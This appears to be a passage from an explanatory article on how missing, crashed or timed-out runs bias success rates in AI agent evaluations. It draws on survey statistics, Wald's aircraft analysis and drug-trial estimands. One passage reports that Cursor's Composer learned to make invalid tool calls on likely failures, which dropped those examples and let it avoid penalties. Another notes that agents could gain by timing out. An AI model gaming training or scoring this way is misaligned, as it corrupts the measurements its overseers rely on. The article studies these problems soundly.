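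Ren and Ahn argue that outcomes are not missing at random because users who fail silently leave first. Their full log provides no test of this, and one of its figures seems to conflict with it. Users returned within seven days after 79.1% of failures but after only 60.4% of successes. But a failure here means the agent did not properly deliver an answer, which a user can often see at once. Someone who receives a plausible but wrong answer may behave differently, and that session would not count as a failure under this definition.

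### Counting complaints

Another approach is to count only failures that users object to. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 coding sessions for misalignment, which they defined as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. A language model extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass kept 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The count leaves out failures where the developer silently rejects the output, repairs the code by hand or leaves without complaint.

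The logs also omit some kinds of problems more than others. Tang and colleagues point out that developers tend to object when an agent breaks an explicit rule or does more than they asked, but often fix small coding errors themselves. Rule violations appeared in 38% of the episodes and faulty code in 18%, but these figures may understate how common faulty code is relative to rule violations. About 91% of the episodes also had no visible resolution in the logs.

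Closer supervision can also produce more recorded failures. Sessions in code editors had 0.132 episodes per user turn, compared with 0.051 in command-line sessions, where developers tend to hand over larger pieces of work. This may be partly because people working in an editor watch each change and object more often.

Potts and Sudhof found in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) that this effect can be very large in ordinary chat. Language models detected a failure in 64% of conversations with the most fluent users and in 24% of those with the least fluent. But 59% of the most fluent users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least fluent. Counting only visible failures gives rates of about 38% and 3%, which raises the ratio between the two groups from less than 3 to about 13. Part of this effect comes from the method, because the model that rated fluency treated repeated refinement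 of answers as a sign of fluency.

### Sessions that never reach the dataset

Some sessions never reach public logs, so no one can search them for complaints. SWE-chat covers only developers who installed the logging tool Entire.io, chose to record their sessions and worked in public repositories. About 16% of its sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. Baumann and colleagues warn that these early adopters may not represent other users. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat and the rest from chat histories that developers had also chosen to publish.

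SWE-chat also leaves out sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent produced, because the logs of those sessions are never committed. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions from 0 to 100, and the mean was 73.2. If the missing sessions made up a share *a* of all sessions and each scored zero, the true mean would be (1 − *a*) × 73.2. Baumann and colleagues give 65.9, 58.6 and 51.2 for shares of 10%, 20% and 30%. The actual share is unknown, and zero may be too low a score for a session in which the user threw the code away but learned something from it.

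### Which later traces can stand in for the outcome?

A commit is probably the best evidence of success, provided that it matches the task and the user reviewed it. In SWE-chat, the agent's last action before finishing a turn was most often a version-control command, such as committing or publishing the work, so a commit may show only that the agent reached its last step. A commit can also contain bad code. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits where the agent had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it.

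A missing commit means little if the user wanted an explanation of existing code, which was the most common specific request in SWE-chat. Analysts must also match each commit to the right session, and Baumann and colleagues could do this unambiguously for only 47.7% of sessions.

A repeated request is better evidence of failure, especially when it comes quickly. In Ren and Ahn's full log, 38.6% of the sessions that came next after a failure repeated the request, compared with 6.4% after a success. The median time before users returned was 9 minutes after a failure and 18.2 hours after a success. But most failures did not lead to a repeat, and most repeats probably did not follow a recorded failure. Only 5.6% of sessions contained a failure. Even if all of those sessions ended in failure, only about a third of repeats would have followed one, after accounting for the higher return rate after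 failures. Some of the other repeats may have followed failures that the rules missed, but some may also be routine, such as a request for the same report every Monday.

The measure also depends on wording. Ren and Ahn split each request into pairs of adjacent characters and count a repeat when at least 60% of the distinct pairs across two requests appear in both. A request for the same thing in different words does not count as a repeat.

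A reverted or deleted change shows that the user did not keep the work, but not why. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions of agent-written code and found that 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form. Even in those cases, the user may have changed the goal or used the draft to find a better design. A change that survives is also ambiguous, since the user may never have read it. When the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived into the commit, compared with 55.9% when the developer wrote part of it. Baumann and colleagues note that less scrutiny could explain the difference.

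These traces can become less reliable once a company trains a model on them. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses people's responses as a training signal for its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this training increased the persistence of the agent's edits by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But such messages also become rarer if dissatisfied users leave.

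Cursor's training system for its Composer model originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which removed those examples from the data and avoided the penalty for failing. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

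## How far can missing reports move a success rate?

The error in a success rate depends on how many runs left no report and how their results differed from the rest. Here, "success rate" means the share of reporting runs that passed an independent check. Statisticians call this a complete-case estimate. Because the check determines each outcome, agents' false claims don't affect the error.

Let p1 be the success rate of the reported runs, p0 that of the unreported runs, and p the rate over every launched run. Reported runs make up a share π of the total, so

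p = πp1 + (1 − π)p0

Subtracting this from p1 gives the bias of the complete-case estimate:

p1 − p = (1 − π)(p1 − p0)

The bias in a reported success rate is the share of runs that go unreported times the difference in success rate between reported and unreported runs. Bose, of the US National Center for Education Statistics, gives the same formula for survey nonresponse. For the invented agent A, the bias is 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.10, so its reports show a success rate of 70% when the true rate is 60%. Counting all 200 unreported runs as failures would give 56%, which is too low.

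The bias is the share of runs with missing reports multiplied by the difference in success rate between runs with and without reports, so losing many reports does little harm if the two groups succeed at similar rates. In the browser tests by Yin and colleagues, GPT-5.4 working from screenshots had similarly low success rates in finished and unfinished runs, so dropping its many unfinished runs would change its score by about one point at most.

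A wide gap also causes little bias if few runs are missing. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long professional tasks with a five-hour limit. The 3.8% of runs that reached the limit had a mean score of 20.7, compared with 33.2 for the others. Dropping the runs that reached the limit would raise the overall mean by only about 0.5 points.

In the browser tests, the text version of Claude Opus 4.7 left many runs unfinished, and its finished runs passed much more often than its unfinished ones. Counting only the finished runs would raise its pass rate from 32% to 45%.

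Coverage alone is therefore a poor guide to the error. A compilation of 59 survey studies found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias, according to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013). But low coverage is probably a worse sign for agents than for surveys, because much of what stops an agent from reporting also makes it more likely to fail.

Some benchmarks publish complete-case rates. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which tests models on professional spreadsheets, leaves out attempts that end in an error, including provider failures and a 60-minute timeout. But it grades an attempt that reaches the 200-turn limit as an empty response. An unfinished attempt therefore counts against an agent that takes many quick turns, but may be left out if the agent works slowly.

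*GDP.xlsx* limits one source of bias by computing a pass rate for each task and averaging those rates. Suppose an agent passes 18 of 20 attempts at an easy task and 6 of 20 at a hard one. A provider outage then removes 10 of the hard attempts at random, including 3 passes. Pooling the remaining attempts gives 21 out of 30, or 70%, although the agent passed 60% of all 40. Averaging the two tasks' rates, 90% and 30%, still gives 60%. This doesn't work if the hard task's failures are more likely to go missing than its passes.

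### When the bias is zero or negative

The bias is zero when no reports are missing, or when runs with and without reports succeed equally often. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how a model's environment affects its behaviour, probably came close to the second case. About 6% of its samples failed to complete. More than 95% of the errors came from external infrastructure, such as a failure to fetch the key for the model's servers, and they came in bursts when every new run failed. The researchers inferred that most of these runs had stopped before the model produced any output. If so, their loss could not depend on what the model did.

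The bias is negative when the missing runs have a higher success rate than the reported ones. This can happen when people close a session as soon as they have what they need, before the agent reports. In another invented example, users close 200 of 1,000 runs early, and 180 of those had succeeded. If 560 of the other 800 succeeded, the reported success rate is 70%, but the true rate is 74%. The bias is 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.90), or −4 points.

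Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a similar case, an experiment on the MSN website that increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16. Some users engaged so much with the longer carousel that an algorithm mistook them for bots and removed them from the analysis, which made engagement seem to fall. Once the team fixed this, engagement was higher with the longer carousel.

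Excluding incomplete data can have the same effect in agent research. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested whether models could improve the software they run in, called a harness, using the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3. In one check, the researchers excluded seven lineages, or series of harness versions, that were affected by incomplete attempts. All seven had originally improved, and excluding them cut the estimated gain on held-out games to 1.02.

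Missing reports can also bias the success rate in opposite directions and cancel out, in which case recovering only some of them can make the estimate worse. Suppose that 50 of an agent's 200 unreported runs were stuck in loops and 5 of them succeeded, while users closed the other 150 early and 135 of those succeeded. In total, 140 of the 200 succeeded, or 70%. If the 800 reported runs also had a 70% success rate, the bias is zero. If a developer then makes the looping runs report, without changing their outcomes, the reports show 565 successes in 850 runs, or 66.5%, while the true rate is still 70%.

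### Why more runs do not help

More runs do not reduce the bias if the shares and rates stay the same, because the bias formula does not include the number of runs. Agent A's 800 reports give a conventional 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 73%. If A made 100,000 runs with the same proportions, its 80,000 reports would give a narrower interval, from 69.7% to 70.3%. Both intervals exclude the true rate of 60%, but the narrower one looks more trustworthy.

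Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, wrote the error in a form that separates the quality of a dataset from its size. In the notation used here, his identity is

p1 − p = ρ × √((1 − π)/π) × σ

ρ is the correlation between reporting and success across all launched runs. The middle term depends only on coverage. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the outcome, which equals √(p(1 − p)) for a success rate p.

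Meng's identity is the bias formula rearranged. The covariance between reporting and success is π(1 − π)(p1 − p0). Dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(π(1 − π)) and σ, gives ρ, and substituting that ρ into the identity gives (1 − π)(p1 − p0) again. For agent A, σ is about 0.49 and the middle term is 0.5, so an error of 0.10 requires a correlation of about 0.41. If A's reports had gone missing purely at random, a typical correlation would have been about 0.03 in either direction.

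Meng also asked how large a random sample would have to be to be equally accurate. A random sample of n runs has an expected squared error of about p(1 − p)/n. For agent A, setting 0.24/n equal to 0.10² gives n = 24. Its 800 reports are about as accurate as 24 randomly chosen runs that the evaluator checks, including any that did not report. The answer would still be 24 if A had produced 80,000 reports.

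A's correlation is invented but realistic. The browser results for the text version of Opus 4.7 imply a correlation of about 0.39 between finishing and passing. Its 336 finished runs estimate its overall pass rate about as accurately as 12 randomly chosen runs would.

When coverage is low, a much weaker correlation can be enough to bias the result. The coverage term is almost 10 at 1% coverage, compared with 0.5 for agent A. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump in 2016 and reporting it to a large election survey. With answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, a correlation of that size would make the result only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

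Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, found the same problem in COVID-19 surveys. By May 2021, a Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of adults with a first vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. In April it had been less accurate than a random sample of 10 people would be. An online panel with about 1,000 responses per wave was 4.2 points too high in mid-May. Its organisers recruited by post and gave tablets to people without internet access.

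An evaluator cannot calculate the correlation ρ from the reports, because they leave out the runs that did not report. Meng suggests measuring it where the truth later becomes known, as it does after an election, and using the result as a guide to similar data. For agents, evaluators could measure it on a benchmark that grades unfinished runs. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, emphasises that this approach is limited because ρ can change even when the selection process does not.

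For example, Agent A reports on about 93% of its successful runs and 60% of its failed runs. If those shares stayed the same while its true success rate rose to 95%, the correlation between success and reporting would fall from 0.41 to 0.26. A correlation measured on one set of tasks may therefore not apply to an easier set, even if crashes and limits prevent the same shares of successful and failed runs from being reported.

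The same reply notes that the framework covers sampling bias but not other survey errors. Meng likewise requires trustworthy recorded values. If the check passes bad work, the success rate will be wrong even if no reports are missing.

### A reversed ranking

Agents A and B, both invented, have very different amounts of bias, so it would not cancel out in a comparison of their success rates the way equal amounts would.

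| Invented example | Success, reported runs | Success, unreported runs | Share unreported | Bias | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 20% | 20% | 10.0 points | 60.0% |
| Agent B | 65% | 25% | 2% | 0.8 points | 64.2% |

A's success rate is 5 points higher than B's in the reports but 4.2 points lower over all runs. A standard significance test on the reports would give A's lead a p-value of about 0.025, so an evaluator could publish the wrong ranking as statistically significant. The ranking reverses because the agents' biases differ by 9.2 points, which is more than the true 4.2-point difference between their success rates. If A's reported and unreported runs kept their success rates of 70% and 20%, A's overall success rate would be lower than B's whenever more than 11.6% of A's runs went unreported.

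In a milder, real example from the browser tests, the text versions of Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost equal pass rates on the runs they finished. But Gemini finished nearly all of its runs, so its pass rate across all runs was about 46%, compared with 32% for Opus.

Differences in loss rates do not always matter this much. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, 0.3% to 5.7% of runs timed out, depending on the harness. If the gap in scores was about the same for each harness, dropping the timeouts would shift the comparison between any two by less than one point.

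Microsoft checks for uneven losses before it shows anyone the result of an A/B test, in which two groups of users see different versions of a product. It uses a chi-square test to compare the number of users recorded in each group with the planned split. If the p-value is below 0.0005, it withholds the result until someone finds the cause. About 6% of the company's tests have a mismatch. Agents A and B, with 800 and 980 reports from equal numbers of launches, would fail this check by a wide margin. But passing it would not prove that a comparison is fair, because two agents can lose equal numbers of runs while one loses mostly failures and the other mostly successes.

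### Changes between versions

The same problem affects comparisons between two versions of one agent. The change in the reported success rate equals the true change plus the change in bias. Suppose the developers of agent A fix a fault in the harness, so that 150 of the 200 unreported runs now leave a report, and 30 of those 150 succeeded. The agent does the same work as before, but its reported success rate falls from 70% to 62%, because 590 of 950 reported runs now succeed. Judged by that rate alone, the new version would look worse. If a new fault stopped those 150 reports again, the rate would return to 70% and the agent would appear to have improved.

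Missing reports can also make real progress look smaller than it is. Suppose 93% of A's successful runs and 60% of its failed runs continue to report. If A's true success rate rises from 60% to 95%, its reported rate rises only from 70% to about 97%. The 35-point gain appears as 27 points because an agent that seldom fails has few failures that can go unreported, so missing reports inflate its success rate less.

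Surveys of volunteering in the United States show how such a bias can distort a trend. As the National Research Council explains, people who volunteer are more likely to answer surveys. As response rates fell, volunteers probably made up a growing share of respondents. Estimates of volunteering did not show the decline seen in other measures of social capital, and the growing bias may have hidden a decline in volunteering.

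The maintainers of Terminal-Bench now treat a change to time, memory or processor limits as a new major version. Under rules introduced with version 4.0, evaluators must then rerun the agents, whereas a change to the grading only requires them to regrade the old runs. This prevents an agent from appearing better on the leaderboard only because it ran under looser limits. The rules do not cover losses outside the benchmark's control, such as a provider outage that affects one model's runs but not another's.

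### Wald and the planes that did not return

The best-known example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. The statistician Abraham Wald wanted to know how likely a hit was to bring down a plane, but he had damage records only for the planes that came back. The Center for Naval Analyses later reprinted his memoranda as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980).

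In one of Wald's hypothetical examples, 400 planes set out and 359 returned. Of those that returned, 240 had no hits, 68 had one, 29 had two, 12 had three and 10 had four. He assumed that every plane without a hit came back, so enemy fire had caused all 41 losses. He also assumed that a plane's chance of surviving a hit, q, did not depend on earlier hits, and that no lost plane had taken more hits than the worst-damaged survivor.

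Under these assumptions, a share q of the planes hit once returned, so the number hit once must have been 68/q. For planes hit twice, the number is 29/q², and so on. Since 240 of the 400 planes were never hit, these numbers must add up to 160:

68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85, so a single hit had about a 15% chance of bringing down a plane. About 80 planes took exactly one hit, and 12 of those were lost.

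Wald could not have found q without knowing how many planes had taken off. For the same set of returning planes, q would be 1 if 359 had taken off, because every hit plane would have survived, and about 0.66 if 500 had taken off.

He then estimated the danger of a hit to each part of the plane, assuming that hits landed in proportion to a part's area. The engines made up 26.9% of the area but had only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. Dividing the share of hits by the share of area and multiplying by 0.85 gives a 61% chance of surviving an engine hit. The fuselage had slightly more hits than its area would predict, and the chance of surviving one was 95%.

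Microsoft repeats the popular story that Wald advised the military to put armour where returning planes had the fewest holes. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found no such advice in Wald's memoranda, which only estimate vulnerability. But in a postscript he quotes Wald's wartime colleague W. Allen Wallis, who wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald had accounted for the missing planes.

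Of agent A's 200 unreported runs, 40 succeeded, so a missing report does not show that the run failed. Even an evaluator who knows how many runs were launched therefore knows less than Wald, who knew that every missing plane had been lost and lacked only the record of its hits.

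## Should a crashed or timed-out run count as a failure?

An evaluator who wants to know how often users get their work done should count a crashed run as a failure, unless the agent had already finished the task. If the goal is to estimate how often the agent would succeed on sound infrastructure, the run should be treated as missing data, because nobody saw what the agent would have done. For the invented agent A, which has 200 unreported runs, the common rules for handling such runs give success rates from 56% to 70%.

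### What drug trials do about patients who stop

Researchers running drug trials face the same choice about patients who stop taking the drug, switch to another one or add a painkiller. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline also known as E9(R1), tells researchers to define the estimand before they design the trial. The definition has to cover intercurrent events, which occur after treatment starts and either change what a measurement means or prevent it from existing. A timeout or a memory kill is an intercurrent event for an agent.

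*A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* gives the example of a pain trial in which some patients take an extra painkiller against the rules. Under a treatment policy strategy, researchers use those patients' pain scores as they are. Under a composite strategy, they count taking the painkiller as part of the outcome, for instance by giving those patients the worst possible score. Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what the scores would have been without the painkiller, which can mean discarding the scores recorded after patients took it.

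An evaluator has the same options when an agent times out. Grading whatever the agent left behind is a treatment policy strategy. Recording a failure is a composite strategy, which treats the timeout as what ICH calls "another mode of failure". Estimating what the agent would have achieved with more time is a hypothetical strategy.

A hypothetical strategy needs a precise scenario. ICH points out that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient did not need it. Similarly, "if the run had not exceeded its memory limit" could mean that the machine had more memory or that the agent chose a method that used less memory. Some scenarios are also of little use. ICH notes that a patient's inability to tolerate a drug may be evidence that the drug would not have helped. In the same way, removing the step limit for an agent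 stuck in a loop might only make the loop longer.

The treatment policy strategy corresponds to the older idea of intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers analyse all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to and keep measuring those who stop treatment. Suppose a harsh drug drives away its sickest patients and a mild drug keeps nearly everyone. Comparing only the patients who finished treatment would favour the harsh drug, because its sickest patients would be left out. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* calls it biased to analyse only patients who completed their treatment as assigned, though trials have often done so. For agents, intention-to-treat means keeping every launched run in the total and looking for its outcome however it ended.

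Trials also separate intercurrent events from missing data. Stopping a drug is an intercurrent event, and the patient can still come to the clinic to be measured. If the patient leaves the trial, later measurements are missing. Similarly, a timeout is part of the run, while a disk failure that erases a finished run's log only removes the record. An evaluator who scores the erased run as a failure is guessing its result.

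*The estimands framework* explains that researchers choose a separate strategy for each type of event. An evaluator can therefore count a loop as a failure and treat a provider outage as missing data in the same benchmark.

### Counting it as a failure

*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 146 problems in analysing biological data, such as identifying the cell types in a tissue sample. Each agent attempted every problem three times. A run that crashed or used up its 100 steps counted as a failure. The researchers also compared the results with a complete reference run to find any missing runs, and counted those as failures.

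Counting crashed and timed-out runs as failures suits anyone who wants finished work, and it means agents gain nothing by crashing. Leaving those runs out can be risky in training, as Cursor found when Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls.

Workman and colleagues call their rule, which counts every unreported run as a failure, conservative. It is conservative for a single agent's success rate, which it can lower but never raise, but it can exaggerate the gap between agents. The rule gives 56% for agent A and 63.7% for agent B, a gap of 7.7 points, when the gap in the checked rates is 4.2. It ranks the two agents correctly but makes B's lead look almost twice as large as it is.

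In *SpatialBench*, all 119 runs that used up their 100 steps failed. This is weak evidence that such runs are hopeless, because the benchmark counts any run that reaches the limit as a failure, whatever it achieved. Most were probably stuck, though, since all 119 came from two Grok models that averaged about seven formatting errors per run and often kept retrying. Those models passed 23.7% of their 876 runs. Leaving out the 119 would raise that to 27.5%, about the same as GPT-5.1's 27.4%.

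When few runs crash or time out, counting them as failures hardly changes the results. *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests whether written instructions help agents with specialised tasks, scored 78 of its 9,396 runs as zero because they ended in a runtime error. In 72 of them, a shell command had exceeded its time limit. Agents fully solved the task in 39.5% of all runs, and excluding the 78 runs with errors would raise that to 39.8%.

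### Leaving it out

The *Exception Handling* part of the manual for MASEval, a library for testing agents, recommends excluding failures that were not the agent's fault. In its example, 92 of a benchmark's 100 tasks receive a score and 60 succeed, so the library reports a success rate of 65.22% (60 out of 92) instead of 60%.

The argument for excluding some crashed or timed-out runs is that it is unfair to fail an agent for an error it didn't cause, such as a database connection that times out after the agent sends a correct query. MASEval assigns responsibility based on whether the agent's input passes the tool's input check. If the agent passes text where the tool needs a number, the error counts against the agent. If the tool breaks after the input passes the check, MASEval attributes the error to the environment and excludes the run from the score.

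This distinction doesn't always catch failures that the agent caused. If an agent writes a valid query so inefficient that the database aborts it, the run would still be excluded from the score. MASEval also excludes tasks that exceed their deadline, although timed-out runs on Terminal-Bench passed far less often than finished ones. An agent could therefore score higher by running out of time on hard tasks.

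Other evaluations exclude fewer runs. *Group of Skills* (2026), a study of how agents retrieve stored instructions, excludes a run if an API outage, environment crash or logging failure prevents a valid grade, but counts a timeout as a failure if the evaluator returns a result. This rule fits the earlier evidence on timeouts and outages better.

Excluding crashed or timed-out runs can also make a comparison between agents unfair, even when every exclusion looks justified. ICH warns against comparing patients who avoided an event under one treatment with those who avoided it under another, because the two groups may contain different kinds of patients. Similarly, if two agents start with the same tasks but one loses its hard tasks and the other loses a random selection, the first is left with an easier set.

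In public results on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 problems and Agentless for only 4, although both used the same GPT-4o model. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) calculated in *Rollout Cards* that Agentless leads by 15.6 points if a missing patch counts as a failure and by 13.3 points if it is excluded. The choice of rule changes the gap by 2.3 points but does not change which system leads.

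### Running it again

Rerunning a crashed or timed-out task seems to avoid the problem, because every task ends up with a score. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants on simulated errands such as shopping and booking, with 882 runs per configuration. If the test setup rather than the assistant had determined a run's outcome, they repeated the run on a clean account and used the new result.

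The researchers did 53 further reruns with the model GLM 5.3 Flash because its requests could reach several companies' servers and they wanted all of them to go to one. They chose between the original and the rerun based on which server had answered, not whether the assistant had succeeded. Dropping every run that another server had handled any part of changed none of the main comparisons.

Olieslagers and colleagues also excluded 32 runs in which the simulated user gave a wrong answer that could have affected the grade. Keeping those runs would change each completion and trust rate by at most 0.8 points. Excluding every run with any error by the simulated user would change each rate by at most 2 points. The exclusions therefore seem to have had little effect on these rates, but these checks don't test the effect of rerunning failed setups.

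The researchers did not excuse every run that failed to reach the situation under test. In some email tasks, the trap appears only after the assistant writes to another person. If the assistant never wrote, the researchers recorded no result for trust, and they counted the errand as incomplete if the task measured completion. They did not treat the assistant's inaction as a fault in the setup.

A benchmark can need many reruns. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make software run faster, needed 768 scored runs for its eight main agents. Another 215 runs ended in API failures that outlasted the automatic retries, 108 in infrastructure cancellations and 18 in infrastructure runtime errors. A new run or a continuation of the interrupted one filled each slot. Runs that timed out or ran out of memory counted against the agent. The researchers chose which runs to score by completion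 time and status, not by score, so they could not pick the best of several results.

But a rule that ignores scores can still favour success, because a run's status may be related to how the run was going. UK AISI warns about this in its manual for Inspect, a harness that can retry any sample (one attempt at a task) that ends in an error. If certain inputs trigger a bug in the agent, those inputs get extra attempts, which raises their chance of eventual success.

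A small invented example shows how much. An agent succeeds on 40% of attempts at two kinds of task. On ordinary tasks, the other 60% end in a wrong answer. On tasks that trigger the bug, 50% end in a crash and 10% in a wrong answer. Without retries, a user gets the work done 40% of the time on both. If the harness retries each crash once, the success rate on the second kind becomes

0.40 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.60

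The agent's measured success rate is 75% with up to three retries after a crash, and it approaches 80% with unlimited retries. On ordinary tasks the rate stays at 40%, because the harness doesn't retry wrong answers. Retries therefore make the agent look better at the tasks that make it crash than at ordinary ones.

If an attempt succeeds with probability s and crashes with probability c, rerunning crashed attempts until one finishes gives a success rate of s/(1 − c), the same as the rate among attempts that don't crash. On any single task, rerunning therefore has the same bias as excluding crashes. But rerunning leaves every task in the benchmark, so hard tasks keep their full weight even if they crash more often.

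The bias can be small when a provider outage causes the crash. In the earlier example of connection errors at a constant rate per step, about 5% of successful runs and 9% of failed runs broke off. If the evaluator reran every broken-off attempt until it finished, an agent that would succeed half the time without outages would score about 51%. Reruns are much more misleading when the agent causes its own crashes.

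UK AISI advises evaluators to check whether retried samples have significantly different results from the rest, and Inspect records the errors that led to each retry. This check can miss the effect of retrying if the retried tasks were harder to begin with, because the extra attempts could raise their success rate to the level of the other tasks.

Evaluators can also limit which failed runs they repeat. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that administer computer infrastructure, reruns only failures that occur before the agent starts work. If the agent later breaks a network route or disables an interface, that counts against it, so it "cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". *CheckerBench* (2026), in which agents write tools that find faults in code, allows at most two extra attempts after an infrastructure failure. It reports unresolved infrastructure failures as incomplete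 coverage, separately from the agents' own failures.

Retries are appropriate when the product also retries automatically, because they are then part of the system that users get. A drug trial can likewise define its treatment to include extra medication when a patient needs it. But if users would have to notice the crash and start again themselves, a score that allows retries overstates the quality of the service they get. ICH gives a similar warning about trials that prevent events that would normally occur in clinical practice.

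### Grading what the agent left behind

Many runs that crash or time out still leave work that can be graded. Buchanan and colleagues graded what timed-out runs on Terminal-Bench left behind. Inspect has a setting, `score_on_error`, that scores runs that end in an error once no retries remain.

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* shows the effect with four samples. The first answer is correct, the second is wrong, and the third sample ends in an error. On the fourth, another model is supposed to grade the answer, but Inspect cannot read its verdict.

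| Sample | What happened | Errors left out | Errored state graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Error | Left out | 0 |
| 4 | Unreadable verdict from the grader | Left out | Left out |
| Accuracy | | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The last column assumes that the error occurred while the agent was working and that its unfinished work failed the check. If the work had passed, accuracy would be 2/3. The setting has no effect on errors during grading. Counting every sample without a correct grade as a failure would give an accuracy of 1/4.

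The fourth sample is excluded because the grader failed, not the agent. UK AISI makes the same distinction for unreadable output in Inspect. The standard answer-matching graders mark an answer incorrect if it ignores the required format, but Inspect leaves the sample unscored if the grading model's verdict is unreadable.

Inspect stores the number of scored and unscored samples with each result, but these counts don't include every lost sample or attempt. In the example, with errors left out, Inspect counts two scored samples and one unscored. The fourth sample, which errored, appears only in its own record. Similarly, if an agent attempts a sample twice, and one attempt is correct and the other unscored, Inspect's default averaging gives a perfect score, with one scored sample and none unscored.

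Grading the final state requires fewer assumptions than the other rules, since it uses what the agent did. But a crash can leave nothing to grade. *InfraBench* gives a zero when the environment is too damaged for any check to run. This is reasonable if the agent did the damage but would be unfair after a disk failure.

A finished task is also not always useful to the person who asked for it. If the agent in the auth.ts example timed out just after its repair, the tests would pass, but the user would see only an error and might redo the work. An evaluator who cares about this can require a usable report as well as a passing state.

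### What popular evaluation software does

Readers can judge these choices only if they know how many runs did not finish, and popular software seldom shows this number. Masters and colleagues audited the April 2026 code of 50 repositories that compute scores for agent research, including benchmarks, evaluation libraries and training systems. None showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score.

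The audit sorted the repositories into three groups. In 11 entries the software included serious failures in the score, in 31 it dropped failures without showing how many, and in 9 it logged them separately from the score. The 51 entries cover 50 repositories because simple-evals, a collection of tests from OpenAI, appears twice, as its SimpleQA test handles failures differently from its other tests.

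Repositories in the first group absorb failures in different ways. Masters and colleagues ranked repositories by severity, with the top level for those whose handling of failures could change a number that a paper would cite. One test in OpenAI's evals library treats errors as wrong answers, which lowers the score. SWE-bench is in the same group, but its code removes empty patches from the total, which can raise the score. The split therefore cannot show whether published success rates are mostly too high or too low.

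Masters and colleagues chose the 50 repositories by category, not at random, and included only projects whose own code computes the final score. They left out the main repository of the agent OpenHands, for instance, because its evaluation code is in a separate project. The result describes what the software shows by default, and researchers can still add the missing numbers to their papers.

*SkillsBench* and *Accelerate Bench* both publish tables of interrupted runs, sorted by cause. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, reports that 2,062 of the 2,073 runs in its additional experiments received a score. It excludes unscored runs from some analyses but counts them as unsuccessful when it compares harnesses. No run on its main benchmark failed for infrastructure reasons, so both rules give the same result there.

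### The same runs under four rules

The table below applies each practice to the two invented agents. The rerun figures assume that every new attempt has the same chances as the original.

| Rule for unreported runs (invented example) | Agent A | Agent B | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 70% | 65.0% | How often the task is done when the agent reports |
| Count them as failures | 56% | 63.7% | How often a launch produces both a finished task and a report |
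| Rerun them until they report | About 70% | About 65% | How often the task is done if someone relaunches every unreported run |
| Grade the final state | 60% | 64.2% | How often the task is done when the run ends |

Agent A leads under two of the rules and agent B under the other two. If a company's software checks the result itself, A's 60% is the relevant figure, because a finished task is useful even without a report. If a person relies on the agent to say that the work is done, 56% is closer to what that person gets. Someone who already has a report from A can use the 70% to judge how likely it is that the task was done, but it is a poor guide for deciding whether to launch A.

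Rerunning also hides how many extra launches A needs. Of A's 200 unreported runs, about 160 would report on the second attempt, and 112 of those would succeed. That makes 672 successes in 960 reports, which is still 70%. To get 1,000 reports, an evaluator would have to launch A about 1,250 times but B only about 1,020 times.

None of the four figures measures how often A would succeed on reliable infrastructure, which depends on what stopped the 200 runs. If the tasks A had finished before an interruption would still have succeeded without it, the success rate would be between 60%, if none of the other 160 interrupted runs would have succeeded, and 76%, if all of them would have.

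Recording why each run ended narrows this range. Suppose that provider outages ended 50 of the 200 runs, of which 25 had already succeeded, and that the other 150 were loops, of which 15 had succeeded. Without the outages, at most 25 more runs would have succeeded, so A's success rate would have been between 60% and 62.5%. Excluding only the outages gives 575 successes in 950 runs, or 60.5%, which is within that range. Excluding every unreported run gives 70%, which is well outside it, mainly because this also discards 135 loops in which the agent failed.

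## What do missing reports do to estimates of calibration?

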